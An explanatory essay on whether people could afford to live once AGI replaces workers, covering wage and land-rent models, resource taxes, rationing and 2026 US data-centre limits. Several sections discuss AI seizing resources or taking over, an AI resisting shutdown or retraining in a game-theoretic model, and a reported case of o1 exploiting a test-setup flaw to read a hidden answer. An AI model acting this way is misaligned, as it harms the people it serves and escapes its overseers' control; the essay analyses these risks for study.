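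A larger population of AI researchers would produce more inventions, and Barnett thinks it plausible that these would keep wages rising for many years after companies had deployed AGI widely. He doesn't expect this to last, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology approaches its limits, adding machines to the same land would again lower wages.

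In Malthus's economy, wages couldn't stay below human subsistence for long, because workers would die and the resulting labor shortage would push wages back up. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor. When machines can replace every worker, the lowest sustainable wage depends on the energy a machine needs to do the work, which could be much less than a person needs. Even hardware no more energy-efficient than a human body could do more work with the same energy, because it wouldn't tire or lose concentration. A large enough AI population could then push up the price of land until growing food was expensive, and a person's wages might no longer cover their food.

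Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He considers the first figure somewhat low, and attributes it to his hope that new technology will keep human work valuable for a time. He also allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government. He stresses that he is forecasting wages, not starvation, since people could live on investments, state support or charity. But he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and they couldn't then live on their wages.

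The argument supports the direction of Barnett's forecast better than its dates. He presents the odds as guesses and doesn't calculate them from the equation. A limit that rules out 30,000 years of steady progress is weak evidence about the next hundred, because growth of 1 per cent a year would raise productivity only 2.7-fold in that time. Expecting a collapse by 2125 requires believing either that AI will use up most of the possible improvements quickly or that land and energy will become scarce faster than technology improves.

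*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) suggests that a fixed resource could stop wages rising well before technology reaches its limits. In its model, work consists of many small tasks, and companies automate a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year, so some tasks always remain for people. If investment can multiply every input except labour, wages in this scenario rise forever. If the model also includes a fixed resource, such as minerals, whose owners receive 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, and the wage equals the return on a unit of capital.

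The fixed resource has this effect because it discourages investment. As machines accumulate, each new one produces less, and investors eventually stop adding more. Automation continues, so people have fewer tasks to themselves, until some have to compete directly with machines. Trammell judged that scarce natural resources have a weak effect in an economy not too different from today's. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a fairly small share of income can become important as automation proceeds, although the timing depends on the parameters they chose.

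In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, machines also do research, and technology can improve so quickly that wages instead rise with output without limit. This version has no fixed resource. Korinek and Suh expect that shortages would eventually hold back both production and research, but they don't combine the two effects in one model.

### One model for both sides

Whether better technology can keep life affordable for workers depends partly on what they need to buy. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this and shows where Smith and Barnett disagree. In the model, output is *A*(*H* + *M*)^*a* *K*^*b* *T*^*c*, where *H* is the number of people, *M* the number of machines that can each do one person's work, *K* other capital, *T* land and *A* general technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one and are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land,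 respectively.

In a competitive market, the wage is *a* times output divided by *H* + *M*, and the rent on a unit of land is *c* times output divided by *T*. Dividing the wage by the rent gives the amount of land a worker can afford. If a person needs *s* units of land to live, and everything else they need is cheap enough to ignore, affordability is

(*a*/*c*) × *T* / (*s*(*H* + *M*)).

General technology does not affect the ratio of the wage to the rent, because it raises both by the same proportion. In Korinek and Suh's model, the ratio of the wage to the price of the fixed resource has the same form once labour is no longer scarce.

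Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income and land 10 per cent, so *a*/*c* is 6. There are 10 people and 100 units of land, and each person needs 1 unit. Other capital grows at the same rate as the workforce, and general technology stays the same. The table shows the wage and the rent, measured in units of output, relative to their starting levels.

| Machines | Wage | Rent per unit of land | Affordability |
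|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 90 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 6 |
| 590 | 0.66 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,190 | 0.62 | 74 | 0.5 |

By the time there are 590 machines, the wage has fallen by only a third, but it barely covers the rent on the land a worker needs to live. If general technology had doubled in the meantime, the wage would buy a third more manufactured goods than at the start, instead of a third fewer. But the rent would be 80 times its starting level, so the wage would still only just cover the land the worker needs.

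In this model, needing less land helps. If better crops and taller buildings halve *s*, affordability at 590 machines is 2, and it doesn't fall to 1 until there are 1,190 machines. If subsistence depends mainly on land, technological progress protects people only when it reduces the land they need, so advances in software or robotics might do very little for them. That would weaken the argument of Barnett, who expects progress to protect wages until it nears its physical limits.

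The number of machines has so far been arbitrary. In practice, companies would keep adding them as long as each one earned more than it cost. Suppose a machine does the work of *q* people, needs *m* units of land for itself and its power supply, and costs *k* a year in chips. If *w* is the wage and *r* the rent on a unit of land, the machine's work is worth *qw* and its costs are *mr* + *k*. Companies stop adding machines when the two are equal. Dividing both sides by *qrs* shows where affordability then settles:

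*w*/(*rs*) = (*m* + *k*/*r*) / (*qs*).

The term *k*/*r* is the amount of land that could be rented with the money spent on a machine's chips. Suppose each machine does the work of two people and needs half a unit of land, while a person needs one.

| Land that a machine's chip budget would rent (*k*/*r*) | Affordability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10.25 |
| 5 | 2.75 |
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.25 |

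The top row shows Smith's case, in which chips are so expensive compared with land that companies stop adding machines while land is still cheap. People live comfortably on their wages even though each machine does twice as much work. In Barnett's case, in the bottom row, chips cost almost nothing, so companies add machines until land is the only significant cost, and affordability falls to *m*/(*qs*). A machine needs a quarter of a unit of land to do one person's work, so competition pushes the wage down to the rent on that much land, which is a quarter of what a person needs.

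An economy could move from the first case to the second without any change in people's skills. Cheaper chips reduce *k* and the spread of machines raises *r*, so both lower *k*/*r*. A lasting chip shortage would instead keep *k* high, because companies would bid against each other for the available chips. Smith's optimism therefore requires chips to stay scarce relative to land, not just to be scarce when AGI arrives.

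### Which simplifications matter

The first formula treats all 100 units of land as available for production, including the land that people live on and grow their food on. Subtracting the 10 units people need leaves 90, and affordability reaches 1 at 530 machines instead of 590. The land that machines occupy matters more. In the case where chips cost nothing, the first formula (counting each machine as two workers) implies that affordability falls to 0.25 at 1,195 machines, which would need almost 600 units of land when only 100 exist. If people keep their 10 units and the machines' land also comes out of the total, affordability reaches 0.25 at about 154 machines. Counting this land means that affordability falls with fewer machines, but it doesn't change the level where affordability settles.

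The production equation has a form known as Cobb-Douglas, which keeps land's share of income at 10 per cent however scarce land becomes. This form assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and other inputs. The elasticity measures how easily producers can use something else when land becomes expensive. Korinek and Stiglitz note that land's share rises over time if the elasticity is below one. With the same starting point and other capital again keeping pace, affordability would reach 1 at about 67 machines if the elasticity were 0.5, and at about 36,000 if it were 2. Korinek and Stiglitz expect a low elasticity to encourage inventors to concentrate on saving land, which would soften the effect. The second formula doesn't depend on the elasticity, because it only compares what a machine earns with what it costs.

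The assumption that chips need no land affects the outcome. Chip factories occupy land and use energy, so *k* would rise with *r*, and *k*/*r* couldn't fall to zero. If making and replacing a machine's chips took another 1.5 units of land, the machine would need a total of 2 units to do the work of two people. Affordability then couldn't fall below 1, however cheap the rest of the process became.

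The model also assumes a single land market, in which any plot can house a person, grow food or run a machine. But a data centre in a desert doesn't compete with a wheat field for land. If machines could do most of their work on land and energy that people had little use for, their numbers could grow a great deal before they affected the price of food.

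## The objection that powerful AIs would take resources rather than buy them

The arguments so far are about prices, so they assume that anyone who wants land or energy has to pay its owner. A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to take them without paying. Yudkowsky raises this objection about superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people at practically everything. He is responding to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has far more resources.

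### What Earth's sunlight would cost

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a hole so that Earth kept its sunlight would mean giving up about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. He likens this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can afford it, but that doesn't mean he will hand over the money for a purpose that doesn't interest him. In the same way, a superintelligence that didn't care whether people lived would have no reason to give up even a tiny share of its energy.

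The $77 figure is right if the hole in the sphere moves with Earth. Earth's radius *R* is about 6,400 km and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 150 million km, so Earth catches *R*²/4*d*² of the Sun's light, or 4.5 × 10^-10. A gap that stayed in place would have to be a ring along Earth's whole orbit. That ring would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10^-5, which is roughly 100,000 times as much. The equivalent share of Arnault's fortune would rise from $77 to about $7 million.

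Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave a wider gap for light from the Sun's whole disc to reach Earth. The gap would be about 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere if it moved with Earth, and 0.7 per cent if it were a fixed ring. Other collectors further out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth.

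None of this changes Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI that cares nothing for people won't give up half a billionth of its resources for them, let alone more. The difference matters more to anyone who hopes that an AI would care a little, since such an AI might give up the equivalent of $77 but not $7 million.

Yudkowsky's argument also requires an AI that always wants more energy. He expects companies to build one, because an AI content with a small solar panel would make no money and its developer would replace it. He cites a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 exploited a flaw in the test setup to restart it and read the hidden answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, which falls far short of wanting all of the Sun's light.

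People might offer goods in exchange for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much if he could get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could buy the light only if they could use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. If they could make goods it valued at 50, and it could make goods it valued at 77, their best offer would be too low. Ricardo's theorem doesn't rule out this outcome, because in examples like the hotdog trade neither country can take the other's fields.

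### Outbid or dispossessed

In this example, people have to buy sunlight from the AI. If people owned the light that falls on Earth, and the AI respected their ownership, it would have to buy the light from them. It could still outbid every human user, but people would receive the money.

Suppose bids from AI companies have raised the rent on a plot of land to $100 a day and the cost of the subsistence bundle to $80, while a day's work pays $20. A woman who owns the plot can lease it out and keep working, which gives her $120 a day and an affordability of 1.5. If an AI takes the plot without paying, she has only her wage, and her affordability falls to 0.25. A tenant who earns the same wage, and whose landlord has leased the plot to an AI company, also has an affordability of 0.25.

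Being outbid therefore harms people who own too little, whereas dispossession can harm anyone. Dispossession would also defeat any plan for people to live on rent or dividends, because it would take their property without the payment that owners receive when they are outbid.

High prices could give AIs a reason to take resources. If seizing and holding a plot of land would cost an AI $50 a day, the AI would do better to rent it when the rent is $2 a day and to seize it when the rent is $100. The shortage of land that Korinek and Barnett worry about would therefore give AIs more reason to take land, unless they would also lose something else they valued by doing so.

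### An economy ruled by power

The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, studies this problem with a model in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, rather than trading for it. Gans adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of a harmless-sounding goal that could lead to disaster. If the AI is stronger than everyone else and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them. At first it might use only metal and machinery, but it could do research until it was able to make paperclips from almost anything.

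The AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. It keeps overpowering people as long as the next person has more resources than the AI would use to overpower them. Suppose that 100 people each own one unit of resources, and that overpowering the weakest *n* of them uses *n*²/100 units. The AI spends 25 units to take 50 and then stops, so the stronger half keep their property. If overpowering people uses a quarter as many resources, the AI spends 25 units to take all 100.

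Gans then argues that the AI might choose to stay weak. He assumes that it can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would become stronger than its creator and have different goals, so it would take the creator's resources too. The paperclip AI would foresee that it would end up making no paperclips, so it would never switch the specialist on. It would still create research specialists, because it could control them. Since it couldn't take anything by force, it would have to trade for resources.

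This result holds only if AI systems find their own creations as hard to control as people find AI. Gans acknowledges that an AI that could make itself stronger while keeping its original goals could again take everything. He doesn't claim to know which case is more likely. People might also build a power-seeking AI themselves, for instance as a weapon.

An AI that never took anything by force could still outbid tenants for the land they live on. Gans concludes that AI can't make people worse off if it gets its resources only through voluntary trade, but this doesn't follow for tenants.

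### When trade is worth more than seizure

An AI might also prefer to trade because it expects to gain more from years of exchange than from one attack. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law could give AIs this reason to trade. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them.

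Today an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict using invented payoffs for each side.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

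Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

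This calculation values later trades as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more trades were needed. However, if each trade were worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000, and the AI would do better by attacking. With these payoffs, trading is better than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. Each side must also expect the other to keep the peace, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

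They also point out that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Each would then prefer any peaceful division that gave it more than that, so people could get 40 to 60 per cent without a war. But if AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent, AI could expect about 94 per cent from fighting, and people would get only about 5 to 6 per cent in any peace both sides would accept. Whether people could live on that would depend on how much there was to divide and how they shared it.

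In the long run, the proposal works only if AI systems still want something from people. AI systems might buy land and other resources at first, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would end once people had sold what they had. After that, people would need to offer useful work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible, but is short of chips, hires people to maintain its servers because running robots would use computing time it could spend finding primes.

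Like Smith's argument about wages, this one works only if AI is limited by chips rather than energy. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would help end an energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power. They concede that the incentive to trade would also disappear if an AI were so powerful that it could win a war at almost no cost, or if it had no limits on what it could do.

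### Whether AIs need people's property rights

Barnett, who forecast that wages could fall below subsistence, takes a similar view of legal rights. In his 2024 post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that people would benefit from a legal system that gave AIs reasons to avoid theft and violent revolt, although he expects the idea to be very unpopular at first.

On this view, people and AIs could cooperate without sharing the same values, as employers and employees often do. An AI that wanted paperclips could take a paid job and buy them. It might do better that way than by attempting a takeover, which could fail and get it destroyed. Stable laws would also help it make long-term plans. And since newer models would eventually make it obsolete, it might not want to set a precedent that stronger AIs can rob obsolete ones.

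Guive Assadi, another advocate of this approach, thinks it could work even if no AI ever hired a person. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that taking the property of people who live entirely on rents would weaken property rights in general, and so threaten what AIs own. In a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he contrasts this with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which AIs still want to employ people. He accepts that an AI with sufficiently violent goals would rebel no matter what rights it had.

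One reply is that AIs could protect each other's property without protecting people's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and AI safety researcher Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody thinks of a farmer as a thief for taking eggs from a hen. Likewise, one AI could watch another take people's land without fearing for its own. Yudkowsky also mentions the European conquest of the Americas, in which settlers upheld property law among themselves but took the land of the people already living there.

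Barnett and Assadi's argument therefore depends on it being hard to rob people without also endangering AIs. This might be true if AIs and people owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts, because an AI that tampered with those institutions would put its own claims at risk. It is less plausible if AIs have their own means of enforcing agreements and can easily tell which owners are human.

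### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI that did not need people might still spare them because it cared a little about them. The forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks it is plausible that AI will be somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since people also raise animals in factory farms.

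If an AI did care about people, it might have to give up very little energy to keep them alive. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. A trillionth of the Sun's output would be almost 500 times that amount. But it would be only about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth now receives, so the planet would freeze and the AI would have to keep people warm and fed in some other way. Preserving Earth as it is would require at least Yudkowsky's original figure of half a billionth of the Sun's output.

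Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could keep people alive if it wanted to, but he doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI want that. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving AI the right goals. The AI would have to keep caring as it became more capable and reconsidered its own values. It would also have to want people to survive on terms they would accept, and want this more than anything that conflicted with it.

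Keeping people alive would also take a tiny share of an AI's resources only if it could already use most of the Sun's energy. While an AI still depended on Earth's farmland and power stations, people would be using a large share of the resources within its reach. If it was willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for human survival, that would not be enough to protect people at this stage, and they might die before the AI had enough resources for a billionth to be sufficient.

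## The case that people could live on ownership, transfers and legal limits

People might not need good wages or a kind AI if the law gave them another claim on land and energy. They could own these resources, receive part of the income from them through the state, or rely on legal limits on what AI may use. Each option depends on AI systems and their owners obeying the law.

### Income from ownership

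Someone who owns the land that feeds them can't be priced out of food, because the rent they could charge rises exactly as fast as the rent they would otherwise have to pay. Suppose that land is the only significant cost of staying alive. A person earns a wage *w*, needs *s* units of land and owns *u* units, and each unit rents for *r*. Their affordability is then

(*w* + *ur*) / (*rs*) = *w*/(*rs*) + *u*/*s*.

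The first term shrinks when rent grows faster than wages. The second term depends only on the share of their required land that people already own. The table shows affordability for people who earn $20 a day and need one unit of land.

| Daily rent per unit | Owns no land | Owns half a unit | Owns one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| $100 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| $1,000 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.02 |

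In December 2025, Trammell and Patel reported in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is real estate, usually their own homes. Most of a home's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and little comes from the land itself. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If demand for solar farms and robot factories raised the price of land, most homeowners would therefore gain little.

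A house helps its owner survive even if it is a poor investment. Suppose the subsistence bundle costs $20 a day, including $8 for housing, and all these prices rise tenfold. A tenant then needs $200 a day, while someone who owns a home outright needs $120. But the homeowner still pays ten times as much for food and energy.

Shares in companies are more likely than houses to gain from automation, but fewer people own them. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the public shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1 per cent. The average household in the poorest half therefore owns a fiftieth as much as the average American household. If dividends averaged $1 million a year per household, households in the poorest half would receive $20,000 on average. Whether that was enough to live on would depend on the price of food and energy. Many households would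 get nothing, since 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because adding machines made workers more valuable and further machines less valuable, which raised wages and lowered returns. That effect would end once machines can replace workers. A family that had spent its savings could then no longer recover by working, so they suggest that the law might need to limit how fast people can spend their assets.

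The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. Capital keeps growing without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine must return more than 33 per cent, however many already exist. If returns drop below that, investment levels off, perhaps with 70 or 80 per cent of income going to capital and the rest to workers.

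This is a good reason to expect wages to remain part of people's income, but it doesn't show that people could live on their wages. Albrecht notes that the returns to adding machines would diminish if production needed land. A land shortage that stopped investors from adding machines could also make food expensive, so labour could keep a fifth of income while a day's wage bought less than a day's food.

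### Taxing capital and taxing land

Trammell and Patel's main remedy for inequality is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich. Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying it. Suppose savers will fund a $100 machine only if it earns them $5 a year after depreciation. Under a 50 per cent tax, the machine has to earn $10 before tax, so companies stop buying machines that would have earned between $5 and $10. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. Coordination between countries would stop capital from moving abroad, but savers could still escape the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

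But Albrecht's model doesn't include land. If machines compete with workers for jobs and land, fewer machines can make workers better off. In the earlier model of Smith's and Barnett's cases, a tax on chips has the same effect as a chip shortage, because it makes companies stop adding machines sooner. If chips were cheap enough that affordability had settled at 0.5, a tax that tripled their cost would raise affordability to at least 1, even before the government spent the revenue.

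A capital tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel accept, and it would be hard for one country to impose alone. They imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital returns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At 100 per cent a year, this takes no more than a year.

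Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Suppose a field rents for $100 a year, the most its best use is worth to any tenant, and the state takes $60 of that. The landlord would still rather keep $40 than leave the field empty, and can't pass the tax on by charging $160 because no tenant would pay it. The field stays in use at the same rent. In practice, tax officials would have to separate the value of the land from that of improvements such as irrigation, which is often difficult. A tax that also fell on irrigation would discourage farmers from installing it.

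Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that because taxing land doesn't reduce production, AI could leave everyone better off, even if it lowers wages. Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and landowners 40. AI then doubles output, but wages fall to 30 and land rents rise to 170. If the state takes 50 of the rents in tax and gives the money to workers, output stays at 200, and workers end up with 80 and landowners with 120. A government might not make that transfer, however.

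### A tenth of the rent

A share of the rent protects people better than a fixed payment, because it grows with the price of land. In the earlier model, ten people each need one of the economy's 100 units of land. If each unit rents for $1 a day, total rent is $100, and a tax of a tenth gives each person $1, enough to rent the unit they need. If the rent rises to $1,000 a unit, the same tax gives each person $1,000, which is still enough. A fixed payment of $5 a day would cover five times the original rent, but only half of 1 per cent of the new one.

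If the state takes a fraction *t* of the rent on *T* units of land and divides it among *N* people who each need *s* units, the payment alone gives them an affordability of *tT*/(*Ns*). This depends on the population but not on the level of rent. If there are 100 units of land and each person needs one, supporting 50 people would take half of the rent, and no tax could support 150.

A tenth is enough here because land is assumed to be the only cost of staying alive, which is far from true today. Trammell and Patel estimate that the owners of natural resources receive around 5 per cent of world income. If world output were $20,000 per person per year, taxing all of this income away would raise $2.74 per person per day. The World Bank's average cost of a healthy diet in 2025 was $4.28 a day, much of which pays for labour and machinery rather than land.

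If output rose tenfold and resource owners still received 5 per cent of it, the same tax would raise $27 a day, which would be enough unless food became more than six times as expensive. If land and energy became scarcer, people would need more support, but the owners' share might also rise, and the tax would then raise more. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 per cent eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though perhaps not for a long time.

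Trammell and Patel nevertheless consider such taxes insufficient, because a tax on 5 per cent of income can't do much to equalise the other 95 per cent. This is a strong objection if the aim is to limit inequality, but keeping everyone alive is a more modest aim. A government could also use other taxes, such as a flat tax on consumption with the revenue paid out equally to everyone. Trammell and Patel say this wouldn't discourage saving in a simple model of an automated economy.

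### Cash or quotas

Cash lets people bid against AI companies for land and energy. A government could instead reserve some of these resources for people. In a 1977 paper, *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, the economist Martin Weitzman found that the better choice between prices and rationing depends on whether people differ more in their needs or in their incomes.

In his model, a fixed supply provides an average of *x* units per person. The ideal allocation gives each person *x* + *e*, where *e* is how much more than average they need. An equal ration gives everyone *x*, so it misses the ideal by *e*. A market responds to need, but it also gives more to the rich. Let *λ* be how much an extra dollar matters to a person, with an average of 1 and higher values for poorer people. Let *p* be the price and *B* the strength of people's response to it. The market then gives each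 person *x* + *e* − *Bp*(*λ* − 1), so it misses by *Bp*(*λ* − 1). Weitzman squares these errors and averages them over the population. The market does better if

Var(*e*) > *B*²*p*² Var(*λ*),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely people differ.

Suppose half of people need 11 units of electricity and half need 9. In each group, half are rich, with a *λ* of 0.5, and half are poor, with a *λ* of 1.5. A ration of 10 units per person gives everyone 1 unit too much or too little. When *Bp* is 1, the market does better, because it gives each rich person half a unit too much and each poor person half a unit too little. If the price quadruples, the market's errors grow to 2 units, and the ration does better.

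If AI makes the goods people need to survive scarce, Weitzman's result favours rationing them. People's minimum needs for food are fairly similar, while their incomes could become extremely unequal, and income has more influence over who gets what when prices are higher. But Weitzman warns that his comparison leaves out where the money goes, which "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". If the state shared the rent equally, incomes would be more equal and the market would do better.

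He also points out that letting people sell their rations makes both buyer and seller better off in their own judgment. If everyone had a right to one unit of land, and an efficient farm could feed a person from a quarter of a unit, people could lease the other three-quarters to AI companies and live on more than bare subsistence. A right that people can lease out works much like a share of the rent. Banning permanent sales would protect people who might otherwise sell the right and have nothing left to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested a human "reservation" because of this danger.

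A cap on AI's use of resources can leave enough for everyone, but it doesn't give each person a right to a share. In the earlier example, a country generates 100 units of electricity and its people need 60. Limiting AI to 40 leaves enough for them, however much AI companies would pay for more. But richer people might use more than they need, leaving the poor unable to afford their part of the 60. Poor people might therefore need cash as well as a cap, but far less than if they had to outbid AI companies. A cap would also waste electricity if generation grew and the government didn't raise the limit.

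### American limits on data centres in 2026

American politicians proposed or adopted several limits on data centres in 2026. The most sweeping was the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres, which the bill defines partly by an electrical load above 20 megawatts. According to Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026), the ban would have no end date. Congress could lift it only after passing laws that, among other things, stopped data centres from raising electricity bills and made companies share the wealth from AI with the American people. The bill thus combines a limit on AI with transfers, but doesn't specify their size.

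The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium when the sponsors introduced the bill. Some argued that a moratorium would hand the lead in AI to China. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs and raise costs for families. Even Noah Smith, who wants long-run limits, opposes a ban for now.

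The bill's prospects have since improved somewhat. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, where data centres were a major issue. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Congress had not passed it, and President Trump's administration was still promoting data centres.

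On 3 August, without waiting for Congress, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to join the state's main power grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order paused grid approvals for a first group of large projects, known as Batch Zero. Requests to connect to the grid totalled an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

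Many of those projects may never be built. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that the grid operator ERCOT provisionally accepted 362 large electricity users into Batch Zero and excluded 373. The accepted users alone requested 191.8 gigawatts, roughly twice the state's record demand. They must now show they are ready to build, for example with a lease or permits. ERCOT also sent 461 data centres about 130 questions on topics such as water, power supply and ownership, and planned to present the results in December.

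On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to state permits for data centres. The pause has no fixed end date and depends on the audits, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Abbott also told the state's utility regulator to make data centres pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need, without passing the cost on to households. New connection standards require developers to make non-refundable payments, provide financial security and sign long-term contracts with minimum bills. These requirements make households less likely to have to pay for a project's power lines if the company abandons it.

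New York has also passed a moratorium on new data centres, and fourteen other states have considered restrictions, according to WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. In March, Trump obtained commitments from large technology companies to develop their own power generation. Sanders dismissed these as voluntary assurances.

Rules on who pays for the grid address only part of the affordability problem. A company can pay for every wire and substation its data centre uses and still bid up the price of electricity. If it builds its own gas power station, it can bid up the price of gas. Requiring companies to add as much generation as they use would do more to hold down electricity prices, and Abbott has said he wants to encourage this. None of these measures sets aside land or food for people, and governments can lift the pauses.

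### Whether governments would keep protecting people

These measures show that American politicians will restrict AI when voters complain about its costs. Rising power prices helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, and Abbott's orders show that the issue also matters to Republicans. But governments also need today's voters as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and might treat them differently if that need ended.

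*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the institutions they depend on even if AI improves only gradually and never turns openly hostile. One of the paper's co-authors applies this argument to the state in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Governments now rely on human officials, soldiers and police, have to worry about revolt, and answer to voters. The co-author predicts that AI will weaken all these sources of human influence at roughly the same time as it reduces labour's share of income. A government with AI officials, a robot army and revenue from AI companies would lose little by cutting payments to its citizens.

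Trammell and Patel summarise a well-known theory that industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If it is right, people who lost their economic power to AI might also lose their political power.

Trammell and Patel are more confident that democracy can survive, and they argue that redistribution would become easier as long as it does. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people could keep some power because they could cause destruction, since AI may make it easier for individuals to build biological weapons. That threat seems an unreliable way to secure an income because, as the comment argues in reply, such weapons threaten people more than machines, and a government with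 reason to fear its citizens would have reason to control them or reduce their numbers.

Pensions are a better reason for confidence. Democracies already support many people who no longer work, and those people keep their votes. Most workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire, and under full automation most voters would need transfers themselves. A majority would therefore probably vote for transfers. It is less certain that whoever controlled the AI and the security forces would obey that vote.

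Supporting people need not be expensive. If landowners receive 10 per cent of income, as in the earlier model, giving people a tenth of the rent would take only 1 per cent of output. But a low cost alone doesn't give a government a motive to pay, just as a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight merely because it would lose little by doing so. People would be in a stronger position if they secured their share of the rent while governments still needed their work and taxes.

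How much time they would have is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose power gradually, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If mass unemployment caused enough unrest to interrupt AI development, governments might have to make concessions before they could do without human workers and soldiers.

### Countries that own little

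A government that wants to protect its people also needs something to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could reverse developing countries' gains of the past half century. It could reduce demand for their labour and natural resources, while the companies that dominate AI are mostly in richer countries.

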